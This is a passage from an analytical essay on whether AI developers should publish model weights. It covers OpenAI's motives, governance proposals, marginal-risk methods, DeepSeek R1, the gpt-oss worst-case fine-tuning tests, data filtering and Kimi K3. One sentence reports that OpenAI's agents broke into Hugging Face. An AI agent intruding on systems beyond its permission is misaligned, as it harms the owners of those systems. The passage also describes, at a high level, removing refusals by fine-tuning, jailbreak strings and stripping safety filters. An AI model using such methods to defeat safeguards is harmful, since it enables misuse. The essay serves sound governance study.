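None of these documents contains an instruction from Microsoft to withhold weights, though GeekWire cautions that Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his case. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer argued at the trial that $13 billion from Microsoft had let Altman and Brockman enrich themselves while they failed to open-source their technology. OpenAI's lawyer replied that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That reply answers the charge of breaking a promise but does not explain why OpenAI closed its models.

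The timing of GPT-2's release also counts against the idea that investors alone explain why OpenAI stopped releasing weights. Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft’s Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth* notes that OpenAI withheld the model a month before creating its for-profit arm. OpenAI then published the full model in November 2019, after Microsoft had invested. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so the release shows only that Microsoft's investment did not immediately stop it from publishing weights.

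Other developers' choices provide better evidence that revenue was the main reason for withholding weights. Meta could publish its best models because it earned its money from advertising, while Mistral withheld a model once it wanted to sell access to its best work. If beliefs about danger were the main cause, how a developer made money should have mattered less.

Competition best explains why OpenAI also hid GPT-4's size and training method. Withholding the weights was enough to protect sales, and hiding these details mainly hindered companies that wanted to build an equivalent. OpenAI had seen Google and DeepMind learn from its GPT-3 paper. When GPT-4 came out, Microsoft and Google were rushing to add such models to their products.

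Competition could also be a reason to publish. On 1 October 2022 Altman sent OpenAI's board an email, which Willison (2026) reproduced from the court case. He wanted to beat Stability AI and others to releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The first aim could also reflect worry about misuse, but the second is plainly about competitors. Altman was prepared to give away something close to a product OpenAI was selling, so he cannot have thought that danger or lost revenue ruled out releasing models of that level. OpenAI did not release such a model at the time.

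On this record, competition was probably the main reason for the secrecy about GPT-4, and the need for revenue was enough reason to withhold its weights. Sutskever's concern about safety was probably sincere, but by his own account it would matter mainly in the future. To show that safety alone was enough to make it withhold a model's weights, OpenAI would have had to withhold a model that it could not profit from and that would have helped competitors little. The closest it came by 2024 was GPT-2, which it withheld for nine months and then published.

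## The proposals for an explicit norm and the objections to them, 2023 to 2024

While OpenAI and Meta defended opposite policies for their own models, other researchers proposed rules for every developer. The main proposals of 2023 would have restricted publishing weights only under certain conditions. People disagreed about how dangerous a model had to be before its developer should withhold its weights, and about who had to prove the danger.

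### When a model would be too dangerous to publish

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest argument for restraint. It argued that openness had so far done more good than harm, but that developers should withhold any future model whose extreme risks outweighed its benefits, at least until safety methods and society's defences had improved. Extreme risks meant large-scale physical harm or disruption, such as an attack that kills tens of thousands of people.

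They wrote about "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones because a model that is no longer at the frontier can still help someone build a weapon. A norm that covered only the best models would let developers publish each dangerous one as soon as a better one appeared.

They also worried that misusing a model would cost little. They estimated that Meta had spent $1.7–3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2, but that anyone could rent enough chips to run it for about $4 an hour. Some attackers would not need to run a model for long, because finding a single flaw in the right piece of software might be enough to disrupt a power grid.

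Faults in a published model also spread to the products built on it. Software users generally want updates because they fix problems that could hurt them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes a capability, so some users have a reason to keep the old version. For example, an artist who makes nudes with an image generator may not want a version that refuses to draw them.

Seger and colleagues suggested several ways to get some of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights:

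- **Staged access through an API:** The developer offers larger and larger versions on its own servers and watches what people do with them. If it has to keep adding safeguards between stages, publishing the weights would probably lead to misuse, because people could remove those safeguards. A developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.
- **Access for vetted researchers:** Chosen outsiders download the model or get an interface that allows more fine-tuning than ordinary customers can do. Downloads can leak, as LLaMA's did.
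- **Rewards for reporting faults:** Members of the public look for dangerous behaviour. An OpenAI trial with $20,000 in prizes drew more than 1,500 submissions but found little that OpenAI's own testers had missed.

These methods leave the developer in charge, so it could pick a friendly auditor. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted governments to consider compulsory audits. They also thought a norm alone would probably not be enough, because developers might not follow rules on publication voluntarily, and recommended that governments enforce the rules through licences, liability or fines.

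### What experts agreed to

Earlier that year, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where many of the same people worked, had surveyed experts on what AI companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere, and 51 replied. Respondents rated up to 50 statements, including one that companies "should not open-source powerful models" unless they could demonstrate that this was sufficiently safe.

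On that statement, 29 people strongly agreed, 14 somewhat agreed, one was neutral and seven disagreed. The 84.3% agreement was close to the average of 85.2% across the 50 statements. Because respondents agreed with almost everything, disagreement is more informative. It averaged 4.6% across all the statements but reached 13.7% on this one, which was among the five most disputed.

Company staff were no more supportive of the statement than the other groups. Their average score was 1.24 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for academics and 1.27 for people in civil society. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that support for withholding weights was purely commercial, because the groups were small and some of the invited companies, such as Meta, published weights.

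The survey's wording probably produced much of the agreement, because it did not define "powerful" or "sufficiently safe". People who wanted to publish nearly everything could give the same answer as people who wanted to publish almost nothing. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledged that they had mostly chosen experts in AI safety and governance, and probably ones they already knew. The survey is therefore good evidence of what that community thought in 2023, but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

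The norm in the statement was conditional, but stricter than the one Seger and her co-authors proposed. It required the developer to show that publication was safe, so a developer that couldn't tell would have to withhold its model.

### Review boards and delayed publication

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, asked how a company should decide in a particular case, and looked at fields with more experience of dangerous knowledge. In 2011 an American advisory board reviewed a paper on how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals, and recommended that the scientists remove key details of the methods. Leading researchers then agreed to stop such experiments for a year while officials worked on safety standards. The scientists accepted this delay although the board could not enforce its advice and no law required them to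 wait. The paper eventually appeared in *Science*.

Wasil and colleagues made three proposals for AI companies:

- A review board would include at least one person each from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. It could recommend publishing a model or paper, withholding it, or publishing only part of it.
- Before a major release, researchers would fill out a questionnaire about possible misuse, the effect on competition between developers, and alternatives to full publication.
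- Under "responsive release", researchers would store a dated copy of a potentially dangerous finding in a private repository. They would publish it when another team published something similar, or after a set time.

Responsive release lets researchers prove they were first, much as Robert Hooke did in the seventeenth century when he announced his law of springs as an anagram.

This norm is also conditional, and the company judges each case. Responsive release makes secrecy the default for risky findings, but only temporarily. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that companies could game all three proposals, and that staff who advised against a release might fear retaliation.

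Another weakness of responsive release, when applied to weights, is that the least cautious developer would decide when everyone else could publish. Wasil and colleagues had themselves warned that even if 90% of developers are careful, the remaining 10% may be the ones who release powerful models.

### Marginal risk

Critics of these proposals objected that a model's potential for dangerous use does not by itself justify withholding its weights, because people might be able to do the same harm with a search engine, a closed model or a model they have already downloaded. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors used this objection as the basis for a six-step method for measuring marginal risk, the risk a model's release adds beyond such alternatives.

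The table applies the steps to spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to one victim in order to steal money or passwords.

| Step | Applied to spear phishing |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | A criminal uses a downloaded model to write a different email for each victim. |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Criminals already write such emails by hand, and some get closed models to help. |
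| 3. Describe the existing defences | Email providers filter messages and check senders, browsers block known fraudulent sites, and employers train staff. |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Language models write convincing emails very cheaply. An analyst would still have to show that open models lead to more successful thefts. |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk | Providers can improve their filters, which can use the sender and the links as well as the text. |
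| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | The result depends on whether criminals are short of good emails, or of ways to deliver them and use what they steal. |

In this case the marginal risk is unproven and could well be small. Showing that a model can write a good phishing email completes only the first step and part of the fourth.

The method can also count against publication, as it does for fake sexual images of real people. A hosted image generator can block such images, but Seger and colleagues reported that anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Skilled people could already fake these images by hand, so the model mainly makes this easier and faster. Victims can do little once the images have spread, so the fifth step also weighs against publication.

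Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six studies did not show that open models had made the dangers worse, though the dangers may still be real.

Supporters of a norm can reply that many small increases in risk add up to a large one. If each new release raised the expected harm from misuse by 5% above its previous level, then after ten releases the expected harm would be 1.05^10, or about 1.6, times what it was at the start. Yet each developer could truthfully say that its own release had added little.

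Measuring every release against a fixed starting date would reveal the increase, but it would also attribute to a developer harm that it could not have prevented by withholding its own model. The right measure depends on who is deciding. A lone developer controls only its own release and can reasonably consider the marginal risk. A norm would govern all ten releases, so anyone deciding whether to support it should consider the total risk. Shevlane and Dafoe recommended the same reasoning to researchers in 2020.

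### Who would hold the power

A norm against publishing weights would let a few companies decide who could use the best AI and on what terms. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson's *Position Paper* (2024) listed this among the costs of too much caution, along with lost uses and delayed safety research. AI Frontiers later called the result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of firms.

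The best answer is that publication lets people use a model but doesn't enable them to build the next one. In 2023 the computing to train a frontier model cost $10–100 million, and Seger and colleagues cited a projection of $1–10 billion within a few years. They expected almost all advances at the frontier to come from large companies, whether or not those companies published their weights. AI Frontiers conceded that perhaps only a few firms would be able to build such models, and that those willing to give them away might do so only for a time. On this view, people who rely on open models still depend on the same few companies.

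This answer shows that publishing weights is not enough to prevent concentrated power, but publication still limits what a company can demand of its customers. If the company raises its prices or closes a customer's account, the customer can keep using a model they have already downloaded, even if it is an older one.

Supporters of a norm also disagree with its critics about what competition does. Wasil and colleagues worried, as Bostrom did, that a close race would push developers to skip safety work. They preferred a few leaders with time to be careful, but admitted that this would be undesirable if the leaders were irresponsible. So their argument depends on trusting particular companies, which the critics refuse to do.

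### What safety researchers need

Openness can also make AI safer, because outsiders find faults that a developer has missed. How much access they need for this depends on the work. Seger and colleagues distinguished several kinds:

- Researchers who test what a model can do often need only to ask it questions, which they can do through an API.
- Those who study how to make models follow human values need to fine-tune them. An API can allow this, though some researchers complained that existing ones revealed too little about the model.
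- Those who study how a model computes its answers need nearly full access to the weights.

In their judgement, this last group would have gained little from the largest models in 2023, because existing methods did not yet work on models of that size. Many academics also lacked the computers to run them. Both obstacles could ease with time.

One discovery supports arguments both for and against publishing weights. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Seger and colleagues treated this as a danger of publication, since open weights had exposed flaws in closed models. But the discovery also alerted the closed models' developers to a weakness that a criminal could have found and kept secret.

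The strongest reply to the research argument is structured access, which would let researchers study a model closely without giving the weights to everyone. Seger and colleagues, like Shevlane, wanted an independent body to decide who gets access. This would meet most of the researchers' needs, but only if developers had to obey the body's decisions.

Kembery and colleagues also argued that if current models are fairly safe and later ones may not be, restricting access now would waste the time available to learn how to make models safe. That is a good reason to publish weaker models, and it is compatible with withholding stronger ones later.

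### Where the American government and the Carnegie meeting came out

In NTIA's *Recommendations*, published in July 2024, the agency took neither side. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights at the time, and too little to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government do three things:

1. **Collect evidence.** Agencies would list specific risks, choose warning signs for each, and set thresholds for action. They would test the best closed models in particular, because open models were likely to have the same abilities later.
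2. **Evaluate it.** They would compare the warning signs with the thresholds and measure the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway".
3. **Act on it.** If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could limit access to a model's weights. It could also act elsewhere, for instance by controlling dangerous materials or improving filters for phishing emails.

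NTIA warned against relying on size to decide which models need scrutiny. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests, so a parameter threshold would soon have been out of date. Some specialised models for designing biological molecules are far smaller still.

The plan depends on the government acting within the runway, before an open model gains the ability. But NTIA said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. If the runway lasts months and a new rule takes years, a government that waits for evidence will in effect allow such a model to be published.

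The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had brought together experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in Italy that April. Eighteen people signed the result, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, on 23 July, the day Meta published Llama 3.1. They included Elizabeth Seger and Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2. They agreed on seven points:

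- Open and closed models both have useful roles and will continue to exist side by side, but some models, mostly future ones, may need a more restricted release.
- Openness takes many forms, and publishing weights is not always necessary or sufficient to get its benefits.
- Publishing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do.
- Developers should weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, and test more capable models more thoroughly.
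- There was no compelling evidence that any major AI company had published an open model that it clearly should have withheld.
- Decisions about release depend on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate, so developers should explain their reasons and apply them consistently.
- Open models are not the same thing as open-source software.

The signatories, including people who had disagreed about openness, recommended "precautionary friction" for risky models, meaning staged release or structured access before anyone publishes the weights. This amounts to a conditional norm, though they did not call it one.

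But they agreed on it only in very general terms. The signatories made no commitments for themselves or their employers, and Bateman and colleagues left seventeen questions open. They did not say which models were too risky or what baseline to use for marginal risk. As the ten releases show, the choice of baseline can decide the answer.

### The case for openness by default

AI Frontiers argued that by August 2025 OpenAI and Meta were converging on an unspoken rule that developers should publish older or weaker models and keep the best ones closed. It opposed this rule and any laws that would enforce a gap between open and closed models. It argued that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that they couldn't reduce in a less burdensome way.

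Assessing a risk means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and judging how reliable those estimates are. AI Frontiers considered the estimates for AI too uncertain to justify restrictions, citing disagreement among experts over loss of control, cyberattacks and pathogens. The benefits were easier to see, since developers had already shared 140,000 models derived from Llama and 160,000 from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

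AI Frontiers would still let governments require outside testing before release, and require developers to document their decision. It also accepted that closed developers' controls measurably reduce some risks. Its position differs from the statement in the 2023 survey mainly when nobody knows whether a model is safe. The developer may then publish the model, whereas the survey's rule would have the developer withhold it.

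The main objection to openness by default is that publication can't be undone, so uncertainty is a better reason to delay releasing a model than to delay a product that a company can recall. The article's claim that the best models gave attackers "only negligible advantages" applied to the models of mid-2025, and each new generation, including the open models of 2026, needs its own test.

A rule that requires proof of safety could block publication forever. Users sometimes discover new capabilities months after a model's release, so no test before release can rule out every risk. A workable norm would have to specify which tests are enough.

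### What later models could settle

Kembery and colleagues complained that people were making these decisions on theory because they lacked data. They wanted evaluators to test the same model under different kinds of access, and with both novices and experts using it. Evidence of this sort could settle several of the disputes:

| Dispute | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Can a model help a novice do serious harm? | Trials comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine and older models |
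| How much danger does publication add to API access? | Tests of one model behind its safeguards and after an attacker's fine-tuning |
| Do attackers gain more than defenders? | Records of real attacks and of how quickly defenders responded |
| Can structured access replace open weights for research? | A count of the studies that researchers could not do without the weights |
| How much time does withholding gain? | The delay before open-weight models match a closed one |

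Most of these answers would hold only for a time. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 gave no significant help with biological threats is weak evidence about a model two generations later. The delay between closed and open models can also shrink or grow.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Two people can accept the same estimate, say a one in a thousand chance that a release contributes to a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether cheaper software and freer research justify that risk. Tests also cannot establish whether a handful of companies should decide.

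## DeepSeek and OpenAI's return to open weights in 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Less than two weeks later, Altman said OpenAI needed a different strategy on open models. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

### What R1 changed

R1 was especially good at problems whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team took an earlier DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, had it repeatedly attempt mathematics, coding and logic problems, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. The first version, R1-Zero, learned to solve these problems without worked solutions written by people. During training, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students,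 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, which had further training to make its writing readable, scored 79.8% and ranked above about 96% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model and sell the result. It charged far less for API access to R1 than OpenAI charged for its own reasoning model, o1. It also published smaller models trained on R1's outputs, for people who could not run the full version.

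R1 gave OpenAI less reason to withhold a model of similar ability. Anyone could already download R1, so publishing an equivalent would add little risk. If OpenAI withheld its own model, it could also lose customers to R1, a strong reasoning model that was free to download. Neither reason applied to models well ahead of R1.

Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the release had risks. People could trick R1 into planning how to make explosives, its reasoning could make such plans more workable, and fine-tuning could undo its protections. They rated R1's safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when combined with DeepSeek's "risk control system", which does not protect downloaded copies.

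R1 may also have learned from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues found many answers written by those models in the web pages used to train R1's predecessor, though they said they had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of that training. A closed developer may therefore help its competitors a little whenever its customers post its models' answers online.

### Why Chinese companies published their weights

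Guo and colleagues said they wanted to widen access to powerful AI and help other researchers. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish, which follow from their position in the market:

- **Adoption abroad:** Foreign businesses may not want to send their data to servers in China, but they can run a downloaded model on their own. Some may later pay for other services. Matthieu Lavergne, a French investor quoted in Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy*, described open models in general as a way to find such customers.
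- **Scarce chips:** American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and serving millions of users takes a great many. If other companies run the model, its developer can gain users without supplying the chips.
- **Pressure on competitors' prices:** Any company can offer access to an open-weight model, so providers have to compete on price. This does more damage to OpenAI, which depends on selling access, than to a newcomer with little to lose.

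These reasons for publishing could disappear. A Chinese company with the best model, enough chips and many paying customers would have more to gain by withholding its weights. DeepSeek later made rules that could stop it from publishing some models. The releases were therefore weak evidence that these companies rejected a norm against publishing on principle.

### Altman's answer and the announcement

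Answering questions on Reddit at the end of January, Altman said OpenAI was discussing releasing model weights. He said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, but added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority at the time. Willison (2025) reproduced the whole answer. Tech Brew quoted only the first part, which makes the answer sound more like a decision.

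Two years after Sutskever said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much, Altman took the opposite view. He did not explain whether he thought the company had misjudged the danger of releasing models or the market for them. Competitors had published much stronger models in the meantime, which probably influenced him more than any new evidence about safety.

That spring OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight language model "in the coming months". David Schubmehl of the research company IDC told Tech Brew that OpenAI was probably feeling pressure from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Google, which all offered models that customers could adapt. Chirag Dekate of Gartner, another research company, said most businesses began experimenting with open-weight models because they tended to be cheaper to run. The law may also prevent banks and hospitals from sending sensitive records through an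 API.

Altman postponed the release in June and again in July, the second time to allow more safety tests.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI published two text-only models on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification with few conditions. The table compares them with R1, using figures from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and Guo and colleagues.

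| | R1 (January) | gpt-oss-20b (August) | gpt-oss-120b (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Parameters active at a time | 37 billion | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 6.7% | 16.8% |

Each company tested its own models, so small differences in their scores mean little. But the smaller gpt-oss model could run in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have, while R1 needed hundreds of gigabytes. Less than seven months after R1's release, people could get similar reasoning ability on an ordinary computer. The small models stored far fewer facts, though users could look some up by connecting them to a search tool.

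The larger gpt-oss model scored close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, but generally below o3, its most capable reasoning model of that spring. On an exam translated into 14 languages, it averaged 81.3%, compared with 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3. It nearly matched o3 on health questions. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, without its weights.

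### Testing what an attacker could do

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI had recommended such tests to the American government the year before. Other developers had mostly measured how often the published version of a model refused harmful requests.

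OpenAI asked whether a skilled attacker could raise the larger gpt-oss model to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be more capable than the open-weight models already available.

The imagined attacker had technical experts and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods to produce a version that almost never refused, and other versions specialised in biology and hacking. They did not publish these versions.

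They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. They also tested three open-weight models: an updated R1, Kimi K2 from Moonshot, and Qwen 3 Thinking from Alibaba.

#### Biology

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference on long questions about how to create a biological threat. The published gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. Testing only the published version would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get from it by fine-tuning.

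Other tests covered laboratory work:

- On multiple-choice questions about knowledge that scientists usually learn from experience, every model beat the 63% scored by a strong expert (one at the 80th percentile). None beat 80%, the score for the answers that experts most often chose.
- Twelve scientists with doctorates set the standard for finding mistakes in 52 unpublished laboratory procedures. Every model scored below the 36.4% of a strong expert, though gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models.
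- In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than the updated R1 with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on their other biology tests. In the model card, which is based on the final version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on those questions too. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do.

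Being less capable than o3 is only modestly reassuring, because o3 was close to the experts on some tests. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the best open and closed models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's expert estimate on the multiple-choice questions. In July 2025, OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution.

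#### Hacking

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. On competition puzzles for professionals, the specialised version scored three points below o3. Neither model could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early. The specialised version could browse the web but did not try to in 74% of its runs.

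An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with a formula for the percentage of puzzles solved within *k* attempts:

solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* measures how much a new attempt differs from earlier ones. If *p* is 0.2 and attempts are fully independent (*α* = 1), the model needs 7 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success. If it tends to repeat its mistakes (*α* = 0.5), it needs 39. For gpt-oss on the professional puzzles, the estimate was 367 attempts. An attacker could make that many while privately searching published code for flaws, but making them on somebody's live network would risk discovery.

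These results are for models from mid-2025. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the hacking results cannot justify publishing newer models.

#### How far to trust the results

OpenAI had a commercial interest in a favourable result, but it let outsiders criticise the method. SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, it added the test on unpublished laboratory procedures. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then judged that gpt-oss had not reached High.

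Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged several weaknesses. They had little specialised training data, used fairly simple tools, and mostly measured harmless skills that an attacker would need rather than attacks themselves. They did not fine-tune the other companies' models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. That omission therefore does not undermine the conclusion that the release added little risk.

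### Whether the release rule prevents escalation

OpenAI did not state a general rule for publishing weights, but the study implies one with two conditions:

1. Even after an attacker's fine-tuning, the model stays below High.
2. The model does not significantly exceed the open-weight models that people can already download.

The second condition cannot prevent escalation by itself, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, the High threshold is 70, and developers treat a gain of 3 points as insignificant. Six releases with such gains could raise the best score to 68, and a seventh would take it past the threshold to 71.

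Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any obvious jump, so developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In the example, the first condition would stop the seventh release.

The gpt-oss tests also showed that the standard for comparison can change quickly. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with the updated R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. During the testing, Alibaba and Moonshot released their new models. OpenAI tested those itself and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open-weight models in biology. It might have reached the same conclusion without those models, because gpt-oss's lead over R1 was small. Still, a developer that is unsure whether its model passes the second condition can wait for a competitor to publish something better.

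The first condition is harder to get around, but it restrains only developers that adopt it. If another company published the weights of a High model, OpenAI's restraint would no longer keep that capability from attackers, and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to relax its rule. A conditional norm would work only if competitors accepted the same limit.

Developers must also be able to tell when a model reaches the limit. Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it expected that ruling out such dangers might soon become impossible with current methods. A developer that cannot rule out such dangers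 could follow OpenAI's first condition only by treating uncertainty as a reason to withhold the weights.

OpenAI would probably face this decision soon. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year. If the same lag held for biology, open-weight models would match ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and thought developers would then need new safeguards to keep releasing weights safely.

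### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

One possible safeguard is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, the source of the tenfold improvement cited in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). Some learned from filtered text and others from unfiltered text.

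The filter searched each document for terms linked to dangerous biology and flagged any document containing at least two. Over 90% of documents passed. The stricter version discarded everything flagged. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

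O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models questions about biology related to weapons but not dangerous in itself, and removed those that were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test. When the models could not see the answer options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably harm their general knowledge or common sense.

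The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly weakened safeguards added after training.

But filtering has several limits:

- **Supplied information:** A filtered model can still use a dangerous document that somebody gives it. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes such text, helped with this. It failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document.
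- **Behaviour:** Filtering seems to work for precise scientific facts but not for tendencies such as writing abuse.
- **Scale:** The models were small and less capable than others of their size, and the questions covered only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.
- **Cost of an attack:** The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, which is trivial for the $1 million attacker in OpenAI's study. O'Brien and colleagues thought good training data would be harder to get, since the collection they used, together with its related tests, had cost over $200,000 to make.

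OpenAI's attempt at filtering was less successful. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology collections by about half. Yet once both models had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way. Perhaps the remaining half was enough to learn from. The comparison is also less reliable than O'Brien's, because the two OpenAI models differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose how much data they filtered, which makes such results hard to compare.

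Filtering may be least useful against hacking, because a model with no information about software flaws can't help anyone fix them. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can remove information about attacks without also removing what defenders need.

### What OpenAI did and did not reverse

With gpt-oss, OpenAI published new language-model weights for the first time in more than five years. It also disclosed more about the models than it had about GPT-4, including the number of parameters, the type of chip, and the 2.1 million chip-hours needed to train the larger model. But it described the training data only in general terms.

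OpenAI kept its best models closed, so gpt-oss was similar to what Altman had proposed to the board in 2022, a model good enough to compete with other open-weight models but not OpenAI's most valuable product.

Safety might explain why OpenAI did not also publish o3. It had judged o3 to be below High, but an attacker could have made it more dangerous by fine-tuning it. Safety does not explain why OpenAI still withheld GPT-3's weights when it released gpt-oss, because GPT-3 was far weaker than models anyone could already download and would easily have met both conditions. By then OpenAI must have had other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or seeing no benefit in releasing an obsolete model.

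## Kimi K3 and the dispute over near-frontier open models in 2026

A year after gpt-oss, Chinese developers were publishing models that nearly matched the best closed ones, and American officials began to consider restricting them. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its website and API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 24 July companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

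### A model near the frontier

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the first open model of that size. At two bytes each, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes, so few individuals could run K3 at home, though businesses and hosting companies could. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that K3 was the first open model to lead a public ranking for web development. It also came fourth in the world on an index that combines many tests, a little behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

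K3 was much further behind at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before the weights were due. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July and covers two tests:

- **ExploitBench** gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
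- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into. The attack has 32 steps. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

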